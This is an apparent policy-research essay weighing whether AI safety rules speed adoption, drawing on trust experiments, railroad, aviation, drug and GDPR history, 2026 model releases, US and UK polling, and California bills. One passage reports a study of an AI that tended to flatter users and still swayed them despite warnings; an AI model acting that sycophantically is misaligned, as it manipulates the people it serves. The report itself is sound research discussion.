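People's stated comfort is weak evidence of how they will behave, because they have to predict their reaction to a law they have not seen and lose nothing if they are wrong. Research on robo-advisers, programs that invest money for their users, suggests how much behavior can differ from what people say. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which about 71 percent of investors who had used a robo-adviser said that certification was very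 important when looking for a financial adviser.

In an experiment, Tausch and colleagues then asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group got a robo-adviser with no further information. A second group was told that a reliable agency had certified the robo-adviser's processes as unbiased, and a third was told that a mathematical proof showed it would respect the investor's preferences. A fourth group got a certified human adviser. These differences had almost no effect on trust or on how much people invested, although the median investment was higher for the mathematically verified robo-adviser. Trust changed substantially after participants learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed.

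The money was imaginary, and people may have assumed that a bank would not offer them an unsafe product. Still, the result fits a wider pattern. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels for AI raised trust and another that found no evidence of an increase. Tausch and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, that labels stop adding trust once a system seems trustworthy enough. That would fit Charlton's view that regulation increases adoption most where trust is low.

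Warnings can also change what people say about an AI system without changing how much it influences them. In the experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI that tended to flatter them. The two more explicit warnings slightly lowered their trust in the AI and their stated likelihood of returning to it, but it influenced them just as much. In *AI-driven public services and the privacy paradox* (2022), researchers asked 1,048 people whether they would download an app for a public service that used AI. Participants were worried about privacy in general, but the amount of personal information the app required made no difference to their answers.

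None of these experiments tested a law, and all studied individuals. A hospital or a bank might refuse to buy an uncertified system even if its patients or customers would never ask about certification. To find out, researchers would need to compare actual purchases before and after a rule took effect with purchases somewhere without the rule.

### Railroads, airlines, medicines and apps

Rules can also affect an industry's progress without changing anyone's opinion of its products. American railroads come closest to a literal test of the brakes comparison. On early freight trains, brakemen ran along the roofs of moving cars and set the brakes by hand. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869, and later versions let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive. Railroads soon fitted air brakes to passenger trains, but freight trains were harder to equip because companies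 exchanged cars. A railroad gained little from paying for brakes on its own cars while it still hauled other companies' cars without them.

In the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, Congress required trains to have air brakes and automatic couplers. Coupling accidents fell from nearly 11,000 in 1892 to just over 2,000 in 1902. Freight traffic grew from about 76 billion ton-miles in 1890 to 255 billion in 1910, as railroads ran longer and heavier trains. The economy was also growing fast, so the law explains only part of the increase. The air brake was already 24 years old in 1893, and the law made sure that a railroad using it would find it on other railroads' cars too.

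Aviation companies asked for federal safety rules because they doubted that flying could become a big business without them. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, and the government began to license pilots and certify aircraft. MIT aviation safety researcher Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and more than 4 billion in 2019. Cheaper tickets explain much of this growth, and they came partly from deregulation. In 1978 the United States began to remove its controls on fares and routes, but it kept its safety rules.

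The best-known evidence on the other side concerns medicines. The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, and in 1962 Congress responded with stricter rules. Manufacturers now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval before selling it. In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 a year in 1963–1970. He estimated that the rules cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

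The rules were only one cause of the decline. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs more loosely at the time. In 1978 they reported that the number of new drugs per unit of research spending had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. This leaves a roughly twofold decline that the American rules could explain. Counting new drugs also gives ineffective drugs the same weight as effective ones. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged more than 1,000 ineffective.

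The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the rate of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users. The missing new apps matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which of them would have become popular. Using a model, the researchers estimated that long-run app use is about a third lower with the law than without it, whereas use should have risen if better privacy had won over hesitant users. They did not try to value the privacy that people gained.

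### Can strict rules cause innovation?

The economist Michael Porter proposed in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more innovative, an idea now called the Porter hypothesis. In 1995, he and Claas van der Linde argued that pollution is often wasted material, and that companies overlook ways of saving it until a rule makes them look. They said the savings can sometimes exceed the cost of obeying the rule. Critics replied that companies seeking profit would find these savings without a law.

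Tests have mostly supported a weaker form of the idea. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that when the cost of complying with environmental rules rose in an American industry, its research spending later rose but its patent output did not. In a 2011 study of about 4,200 facilities in seven industrialized countries, Paul Lanoie and colleagues found that facilities under stricter policy did more environmental research. That research improved business performance, but not enough to offset the direct cost of the rules.

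By analogy, strict AI rules would probably lead to more safety research. They would speed up AI as a whole only if that research also made products better. Safety research has done so at least once. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human judgments of their answers, which later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. No law required that work, however, so it shows that safety research can be commercially valuable, but not that regulation can.

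### Mythos, Fable and the June withdrawal

Anthropic's releases in 2026 provide an example from AI itself. In April the company gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. They were to use it to secure their software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company's announcement, describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By November the company was offering the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, was open to everyone, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply for Mythos 5.2.

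This is what the precondition claim predicts, at least for a technical safeguard. The safeguards let Anthropic offer the public a model it would otherwise have kept for a few approved users, but only because the company had already decided not to release such a model without them. A less careful developer could have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, about two months before Anthropic offered the public such a model. It is hard to say what the wait was worth. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

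On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare. Government oversight therefore left users without the models for 19 days, even though the company had added its own safeguards. An executive order that month also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's analysis called the result of these measures a licensing system in practice.

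A wait of the full 30 days would keep a finished model from users for longer than the June withdrawal did. But users would not have started to rely on the model yet, and the developer could design its product around the wait. The brakes comparison leaves out this difference between a known requirement and an order that arrives three days after launch, which a company can do very little about.

### Backlash or delay?

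In September 2026, the *Financial Times* columnist John Thornhill argued that without strict controls, an AI disaster and a backlash to it become more likely. His column appeared in English in The Straits Times as *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) and in Arabic as *التسرع يؤدي إلى إبطاء الذكاء الاصطناعي*. He cites as a precedent the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after which, he says, public fear stopped the building of new nuclear plants for the rest of the century.

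That precedent is weaker than it looks. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only 2 in 1978, the year before the accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they expected and construction costs had soared. France kept building reactors through the 1980s. Germany is a better example, and the Tony Blair Institute uses it to warn of a "Fukushima moment" for AI. After the disaster at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, the German government announced that it would close all the country's nuclear plants. The institute blames this decision for greater use of fossil fuels and higher electricity prices. But no German safety rule could have prevented an accident in Japan. Similarly, careful AI rules in one country cannot protect its companies from the reaction to a disaster caused by a careless developer abroad.

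Thornhill also answers two common objections to regulation. The first is that leading AI companies want rules that would shut out smaller rivals. He concedes that this may be partly true, but replies that nobody lets drug companies sell untested medicines just because licensing hinders competition, and that challengers with more reliable, specialized models should find it easy to comply. The second is that America must beat China. He answers that any American lead would be temporary, and cites the technology analyst Dan Wang's suggestion that China may be happy to let America take the early risks and then learn from its mistakes. The comparison with medicines supports Thornhill less than he suggests, because Peltzman's study was about the downsides of that kind of licensing.

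In *Regulating AI*, the economist Jason Furman wants regulators to count the harm done by slowing AI down. A rule that delays new drugs could lead to more cancer deaths, and one that delays self-driving cars could lead to more crashes. He also thinks regulators should compare AI with human beings instead of with perfection, since a self-driving car that sometimes crashes may still be safer than a human driver. Officials who fear blame have a reason to wait too long, because a family knows when a faulty machine has killed someone, but nobody can identify the patients an earlier drug would have saved.

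Delaying an AI system for a safety review sometimes saves lives overall, even after counting the people who die because of the delay. Suppose that a medical AI system would save 1,000 lives a month, and that one such system in ten has a hidden fault that would kill 50,000 people before anyone noticed. A three-month review that always catches the fault would prevent 5,000 deaths on average, while the delay would lead to 3,000. If the fault would kill only 20,000 people, the review would prevent 2,000 deaths on average, fewer than the delay would cause. With an advanced model, a regulator would have to guess nearly all these numbers.

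Furman offers little direct evidence that AI rules have slowed AI. He attributes part of Europe's lag to the EU's more extensive AI rules, but the study he cites is about the GDPR's effect on investment in technology start-ups. He expects his own principles to speed AI up "while also maintaining safety," so he accepts that the two are compatible. He disagrees with many advocates of regulation about which rules achieve both. Furman would rely on existing regulators for cars, medicines and aircraft, and avoid a central licensing body that large companies could capture.

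Kevin Bryan and Florenta Teodoridis, who study innovation and management, are more concerned with how little regulators know about a new technology. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (2024), they point out that the first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without using the term "large language model." They argue that premature rules can end experiments that might have solved the problem that worried the regulator. For example, a limit on model size could prevent developers from building a larger model that turns out to be easier to control, though nobody has yet shown that larger models reliably are.

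Their main historical example is also nuclear power, but they draw a different lesson from it. Engineers were exploring dozens of reactor designs in the 1950s, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts." Light water reactors became the dominant design worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for either efficiency or safety. Thornhill's account and this one can both be partly true. Three Mile Island was a light water reactor, so early rules may have helped entrench a design whose failures later turned people against nuclear power.

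Bryan and Teodoridis generally prefer to make companies pay for harm after it happens, and would restrict developers in advance only for harms that are "specific, foreseeable, and preventable." AI-assisted hacking is now specific and foreseeable, and the safeguards on Fable 5 were an attempt to prevent it. Companies cannot cover the damage from a catastrophe by paying afterward. For harms that cannot be undone, Bryan and Teodoridis cite theoretical work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, which suggests keeping AI out of high-risk sectors until its use in safer ones has shown that it can be controlled.

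### Which rules fit the claim

Safety measures most plausibly speed up adoption when they address failures that customers notice and developers can fix. A rule that made AI systems more accurate would address the main reason people in Britain gave for not using them. Safety measures may also speed up adoption when each company would gain from a safeguard only if the others adopted it too, as with freight cars. A common standard for testing medical AI could work this way, because hospitals could compare products without testing each one themselves. Porter and van der Linde wanted rules to set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it, and Bryan and Teodoridis give much the same advice for AI.

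The premise that safety rules lead to wider use of AI and faster progress is weak where a rule imposes a fixed cost on thousands of small developers, as the GDPR did with apps, or makes every new product wait for approval, as the 1962 drug law did. It is weakest where a rule favors one design before anyone knows which is best. Some of these rules may still be worth having, but their supporters should not promise that they will make AI arrive sooner. For example, testing models for their ability to help build biological weapons will probably delay some releases, and most users will never notice the test, so the argument for it has to rest on the epidemic it might prevent.

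## What do different groups choose when safety is set against AI's benefits?

Advocates present safety as a precondition for AI's benefits to reassure people who fear that safety rules will deprive them of those benefits. How useful this is depends partly on how many people have that fear and who they are. Pollsters have mostly studied this by asking people to choose between safety and speed, and large majorities of Americans choose safety.

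The polling firm Change Research surveyed registered voters in March 2025. Its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62 percent wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation," while 20 percent preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increased the risk. Gallup asked adults a similar question that year with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules.

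Two polls in 2026 had similar results. Fox News asked whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that polls Americans about advanced AI, asked whether the federal government should focus on "AI safety review" or "AI opportunity" (full wording in its *AI Toplines*, 2026).

| Poll | Date and sample | Chose safety | Chose speed or innovation |
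|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | 62% | 20% |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | 80% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 69% | 19% |

Between about one in ten and one in five Americans therefore choose speed. But the questions differ in what they say people would give up for safety. Gallup and Change Research told respondents that rules might slow AI down, while Fox News let them put the public interest first without accepting any delay. The questions also describe the benefits vaguely. In the AI Policy Institute's question, the safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, but the opportunity option mentioned only helping "American companies develop AI quickly." None of the four polls asked people to give up a new medicine.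 Some respondents may have found it easy to choose safety because the benefits seemed to go to other people.

*UK Compass* describes a British poll on six policy trade-offs between safety and economic opportunity. The public favored safety by between three to one and seven to one on independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright and child safety. Opinion was almost evenly split on digital ID and access to health service data. One reason may be that patients can easily imagine how better use of medical records might help them, but these two questions also raise privacy issues that the others do not.

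Americans also choose safety when it could put their country behind in AI. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might give China the lead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority still wanted the rules, and that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Voters also value America's lead. In the firm's 2025 poll, 65 percent called preserving it a worthwhile goal, including 80 percent of Republicans.

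People who choose safety may still worry about its downsides. In February 2024, a survey of 3,610 registered voters presented arguments for and against several proposals to regulate AI. The Fulcrum reports that majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including that regulation would stifle innovation. Large majorities in both parties supported the proposals anyway. The precondition frame might therefore help to keep the support of people who want rules but worry about their downsides, as well as win over some of the minority who choose speed.

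### Would people accept AI if it came with rules?

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll also asked about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. When respondents had to choose between allowing data centers in their community with no AI-specific rules and allowing no new ones at all, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose the data centers. When the data centers came with "guardrails" on the AI systems inside them, support for the ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose the data centers.

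This is the closest any of these polls comes to the precondition claim, because it suggests that many people will accept AI infrastructure only if safeguards come with it. But the guardrails could include job protections such as worker retraining, as well as safety requirements, security standards and transparency rules, so a voter who cared only about jobs had a reason to switch. The two questions also offered different policies, and neither included an argument for its policy. The answers show that people prefer data centers with rules to data centers without them, but not that hearing that AI's benefits depend on rules would make people support rules more.

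The AI Policy Institute overstates the result in places. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* describes 47 percent as "majority support." Its fuller account, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), reports that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails, but the only alternative in that question was a data center without rules. When another question let respondents refuse data centers altogether, 54 percent of Republicans chose the version with guardrails, while Democrats split evenly, with 44 percent for each option.

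The AI Policy Institute has an interest in finding strong support for regulation, and its January 2026 *New Polling* presented the results as evidence that voters "want lawmakers to act." The institute recruits from opt-in web panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys, and the reported margin of error of 4.2 points does not account for how these people differ from other voters. Fox News drew its sample at random from a national voter file and also found a large majority for safety, so the panel probably did not create the overall pattern, but nobody has checked the data-center result against a random sample.

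Other questions in the June poll suggest that most voters want AI to continue under rules. Voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory safeguards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. They also preferred the safeguards to no regulation, by 78 to 8 percent.

Support was lowest, at 59 percent, for government testing of AI models for national security risks. That question included the objection that testing could slow American AI and give the government too much influence over private companies. It was also one of the few safety questions on which Republicans were more favorable than Democrats, by 65 to 56 percent. Democrats may have been less favorable because of who was running the government. Results for federal oversight varied by 19 points, so a single figure is a poor measure of public support. The questions differed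 in both policy and wording, so the gap does not measure the effect of either.

### Who chooses speed?

Democrats and Republicans differ less than the debate in Washington might suggest. In the Gallup survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored keeping the rules. Fox News found a gap of 6 points between the parties. In the AI Policy Institute's question about safety review, 23 percent of Republicans and 18 percent of Democrats preferred to focus on opportunity.

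Opinion differs more by age. In the Fox News poll, 66 percent of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88 percent of those aged 65 and over. The AI Policy Institute found that half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all voters. Younger voters were also less likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (41 percent, compared with 73 percent of the oldest group). The figure was 65 percent among women and 47 percent among men, though the institute reports that both groups preferred binding oversight to the alternatives.

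People who trust AI are more likely to favor fast development, but most of them still want rules. Vigers and Lall report that 56 percent of the people who favored the fastest development trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 30 percent of those who favored keeping the rules. But the second group is much larger and contains most of the people who trust AI. About 31 percent of all adults trusted AI, and about 24 percent both trusted it and wanted the rules. These figures imply that more than three-quarters of Americans who trust AI would keep the rules even if that slowed development.

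German data show a similar pattern. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people. About 90 percent wanted legal requirements for AI. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model that shows which answers help predict others. Whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity explained almost none of the variation in their support for legal requirements, while their view of the EU's planned AI law explained much more. Even among those who considered that law too strict, 73 percent wanted some legal requirements.

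In the model, people who saw opportunities in AI also seemed to think about regulation differently from people who saw risks. Support for legal requirements depended partly on voting intention among those who saw risks, but only on whether they thought the EU's law was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough among those who saw opportunities. People who saw both were counted in both groups. The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show that a better-designed law would change anyone's mind. But it gives advocates a reason to explain to optimists what a rule requires, because a general assurance that safety helps innovation may not answer their doubts.

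Some of the keenest users of AI are also among the most worried. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). It sorts respondents into 20 groups by attitude, much as Diffusion sorted British audiences for a dial test. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites," used AI avidly and were more likely than average to trust it with their finances. They were also twice as likely as the average respondent to think that AI could soon do almost everything in their job, so a message that promises faster progress may remind them of what they fear. Another group, the "World Guardians," were older, more affluent and less worried about their own jobs, but 60 percent of them thought there was too little regulation, so they hardly need reassurance that rules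 are compatible with progress.

The survey also found that men and better-off people were more optimistic about AI, but only 31 percent of respondents were confident that it would benefit humanity. Many people may therefore doubt that AI will bring benefits, and telling them that safety measures will bring those benefits sooner does not address that doubt.

Voters' responses may depend on how advocates describe AI's benefits. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports on an Institute for Family Studies survey that showed almost 6,200 Americans statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Thirty-eight percent of voters agreed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI would improve lives by speeding up scientific progress, while 18 percent disagreed. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation split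 voters 32 to 31 percent. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wanted to remove red tape so that American companies could win, and 35 percent agreed with him while 21 percent disagreed.

More voters, 60 percent, agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment. The statements differed in length, tone and subject, so the survey cannot show which feature people liked. None of the statements made safety a condition of AI's benefits. The institute tried to word its questions neutrally, but it had campaigned against federal efforts to block state AI laws. The results suggest that an advocate who wants to mention benefits should cite scientific progress rather than winning a race, but they do not show that adding safety to Altman's statement would make it more popular.

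### Officials, companies and other countries

The people who write and enforce rules may be more receptive to the precondition frame than voters are. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that citizens tend to favor safety over innovation, but elite respondents were less likely to. But the elites were also more likely than other people to prefer government authority to private authority, so their greater interest in innovation did not make them want companies to regulate themselves.

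In the winter of 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, 129 American state legislators answered a survey on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that 73 percent chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The other option was that AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and the risks would not be too hard to address. Similar shares of Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (70 percent) chose concern, but the parties disagreed about what to do. Two-thirds of Democrats favored formal regulation, while 53 percent of Republicans wanted less formal oversight and another 8 percent wanted industry to regulate itself. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

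Local officials became much more supportive of AI regulation after ChatGPT appeared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. Across the two surveys, 62 percent expected AI to be good for American innovation, so many officials must have both expected benefits and wanted regulation. But the share who expected AI's overall long-term effects to be negative also rose, from 35 to 55 percent, which may explain the growth in support for regulation better than any argument about benefits.

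More recent surveys of politicians are less direct. In Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), most of the 40 state lawmakers who responded to a poll used AI and thought it made them more efficient. Only 8 percent of the Republican respondents wanted no regulation, although the parties disagreed about whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) describes a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and opinion formers. Fifty-one percent put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation, compared with 34 percent for cryptocurrencies. Penta is a consultancy that sells this kind of research to companies.

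Most congressional aides also think government should regulate AI. In HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 96 percent of Democratic aides and 77 percent of Republican aides chose government as the regulator, and the rest chose private industry. The question did not cover how strict the rules should be or what the aides would give up for them. For a Republican office that accepts a role for government but worries about innovation, the precondition frame could be useful in arguing for a particular bill.

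Businesses that use AI often object to rules that would apply to them. Jacobson and colleagues found that ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed Colorado's 2021 bill to regulate AI in insurance pricing or asked for major changes and exemptions. AI developers are divided. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Anthropic backs Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards and strong federal regulation. Greg Brockman of OpenAI supports Leading the Future, which wants to get rid of differing state rules. Presenting safety as the condition for AI's benefits may appeal more to a company that expects regulation to win it customers than to an insurer that already has customers and may see only the cost.

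Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe, where people are relatively nervous about AI. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America. A larger share of people there might choose speed, but the results for Germany and for Americans who trust AI both show that we can't infer this from excitement alone.

### Two California bills

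State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two California bills to regulate the most advanced AI. One of them, SB 1047 from 2024, would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. Supporters and opponents argued mainly about disasters such as biological attacks and about the risk of driving AI companies away. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models, and that it might curtail innovation.

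Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The governor's office presented the law as good for California's AI industry and said it "builds public trust," which is the first step of Kelly's argument.

The difference in presentation is smaller than it seems. SB 1047 had "Safe and Secure Innovation" in its title, and Wiener promoted it by citing AI's benefits for medicine and climate science as well as its dangers. The contents changed more, since SB 53 dropped the outside audits and the shutdown requirement. In the meantime, experts Newsom had asked for advice had published their recommendations, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Any of these changes could have influenced Newsom, so the two outcomes don't show whether the new presentation helped.

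Californians wanted more than SB 53 provides. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in the state between June 27 and July 24, 2025, before Newsom signed the law. Respondents thought the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm, with industry helping to set the guidelines. SB 53 requires the plan but lets developers choose their own tests.

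### Who delivers the message

People may react differently to the same precondition message depending on who delivers it. When a company says that safety measures will bring more of AI's benefits, listeners may notice that the company would also sell more AI. In June 2026 the survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. According to its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 percent thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15 percent thought they served both purposes equally, and 33 percent were unsure.

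The result shows that respondents were suspicious of industry proposals, but not how much support a proposal loses when a company backs it, because Verasight did not attribute the same proposal to different speakers. The government is not an ideal messenger either. When asked who should have the final say in a dispute over safety, 49 percent of respondents chose the government and 16 percent the companies, but 35 percent were not sure.

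Independent experts may be better placed than the government or companies to win support for AI safety measures. Vigers and Lall found that 72 percent of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for the companies. Among the state legislators, Republicans gave much more weight to private companies than Democrats did, but both parties ranked academics second among the groups to consult on ethical and social issues. Six academics testified or submitted evidence for Colorado's 2022 facial recognition bill, which won more Republican support than the insurance bill had a year earlier. But the bills also differed in other ways, and the insurance debate had centered on racial discrimination, which already divided the parties.

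### How much can any message add?

Support for AI safety rules is often so high that even a persuasive message can hardly increase it. Verasight found that 89 percent of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. If a message won over one in ten of the rest, support would rise to about 90 percent. A survey experiment would need roughly 12,000 readers per text to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Support was lower, at 59 percent, on the AI Policy Institute's question about national security testing. The same rate of persuasion would add about 4 points there, and about 2,200 readers per text would give the same chance of detecting the change. Researchers will therefore learn more from proposals that divide people, or from questions that clearly state the rules' drawbacks.

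In the Verasight survey, 55 percent of adults strongly supported making companies disclose the results of their safety tests, and another 34 percent supported it less strongly. Among those under 30, 47 percent supported it strongly. Strong support therefore has more room to grow than total support, and a message might turn mild support into strong support without changing the total.

Most voters also give AI a low priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues, although 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Politicians can ignore a large majority more easily when few of its members will base their vote on the issue. Support may also shrink once opponents start advertising, especially as many supporters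 already find the argument about innovation convincing. An experiment that measures only support would miss a change in the priority voters give to AI.

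## How do messages that promise benefits through safety perform in tests?

*UK AI Compass* contains the closest thing to a public test of the precondition frame. It is the full report of the British study that also asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity. The research group Diffusion worked on the study with CPS Insights, and the pollster YouGov surveyed a weighted sample of 2,774 adults from an online panel between November 27 and December 19, 2025. The Minderoo Foundation funded the study but had no role in its design or conclusions.

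In a dial test, respondents rated the persuasiveness of five recorded messages while each one played. The messages came in random order. The slider ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50 (neutral), and respondents had to move it at least once every two seconds. After each message, when they had had time to think, they gave it a separate rating.

In the copyright message, the speaker accused billionaire-led American tech firms of using artists' work to train AI without permission or payment, and asked the government to require both. The workers message said that global corporations wanted to replace British workers with AI and send the profits abroad, and called for workers and unions to have a say. The regulator message compared AI with railways and water mains and warned about faulty AI in the systems that handle wages, pensions and doctors' appointments. It called for the AI Security Institute,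 a government body, to have legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. The long-term message warned of biological weapons, terrorism and machines that people can no longer control.

The fifth message, "Innovation and Growth," opened with faster health care, better public services and thriving small businesses. The speaker then said that AI must be built responsibly and clear, risk-based rules for the most serious threats can "build trust" and let people make the most of advanced AI. This is very close to Elizabeth Kelly's argument that safety builds trust and trust leads to adoption. But the speaker also recommended a "pro-innovation approach," promised less red tape and hoped to make Britain a global leader, so listeners who disliked the message may have disliked any of these.

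### Scores during and after the recordings

Innovation and Growth had the highest score after ten seconds, at 62.5, but it barely led the messages on workers (61.9), copyright (61.8) and the regulator (61.4). Only the long-term message, at 53.9, was clearly behind. Ten seconds is enough for about 25 words, and the first 26 words of Innovation and Growth list benefits without mentioning a danger or a rule, so listeners had heard only about benefits by then. The score kept rising as the speaker moved on to responsibility and rules, and ended at 68.7, so the mention of rules does not seem to have put listeners off.

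To see who liked which message, the researchers divided the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI. *UK Compass*, the online version of the report, describes the Market Optimists as mostly men, heavy users of AI and the only group in which most people are excited about it. The Hopeful Regulators use AI just as much but are split between excitement and concern. The Pragmatic Sceptics are also heavy users, but 81 percent are concerned. Among the Alarmed Populists, 97 percent are concerned and only 3 percent trust the government to control AI. The Disengaged Traditionalists are the oldest group and the least likely to have used AI. About a quarter of the Uncertain Middle are unsure whether they are excited or concerned.

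The groups gave these ratings after they had had time to think:

| Group | Share of adults | Copyright | Regulator | Workers | Long-term | Innovation and Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 84 | 79 | 79 | 77 | 61 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 83 | 77 | 77 | 71 | 66 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 69 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
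| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 70 | 69 | 65 | 68 | 75 |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 66 | 61 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| Everyone | 100% | 75.4 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 67.1 |

The report gives two overall scores for the regulator message, 72.7 in a chart and 70.4 in the text. Averaging the six groups' scores, weighted by group size, gives 72.7. The 70.4 is the long-term message's score and looks like a mistake.

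Innovation and Growth came last, although its score of 67.1 is still well above the midpoint. The Alarmed Populists' average rating fell from 64 while listening to 61 afterwards, and the Uncertain Middle's fell from 64 to 60, while the Market Optimists' rose from 65 to 75. Diffusion concludes that the message's broad support "collapses on reflection" and that most groups ended up less persuaded, but its own figures don't support this. The Pragmatic Sceptics, Disengaged Traditionalists and Hopeful Regulators also rose, by between 2 and 6 points, and the two groups that fell make up about 31 percent of adults. The Uncertain Middle numbered only about 300 people. If their ratings had a typical spread of 25 points, the margin of error on their average would be nearly 3 points, so a 4-point fall is weak evidence of a real change.

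The gap between the highest and lowest groups was about 16 points for Innovation and Growth, smaller than for the regulator message (nearly 19) or the copyright message (18), although the report also calls it the most polarizing message after reflection. The message stands out because the Market Optimists rated it higher than any other group did. The Alarmed Populists and Pragmatic Sceptics rated each of the other four messages higher than the Market Optimists did.

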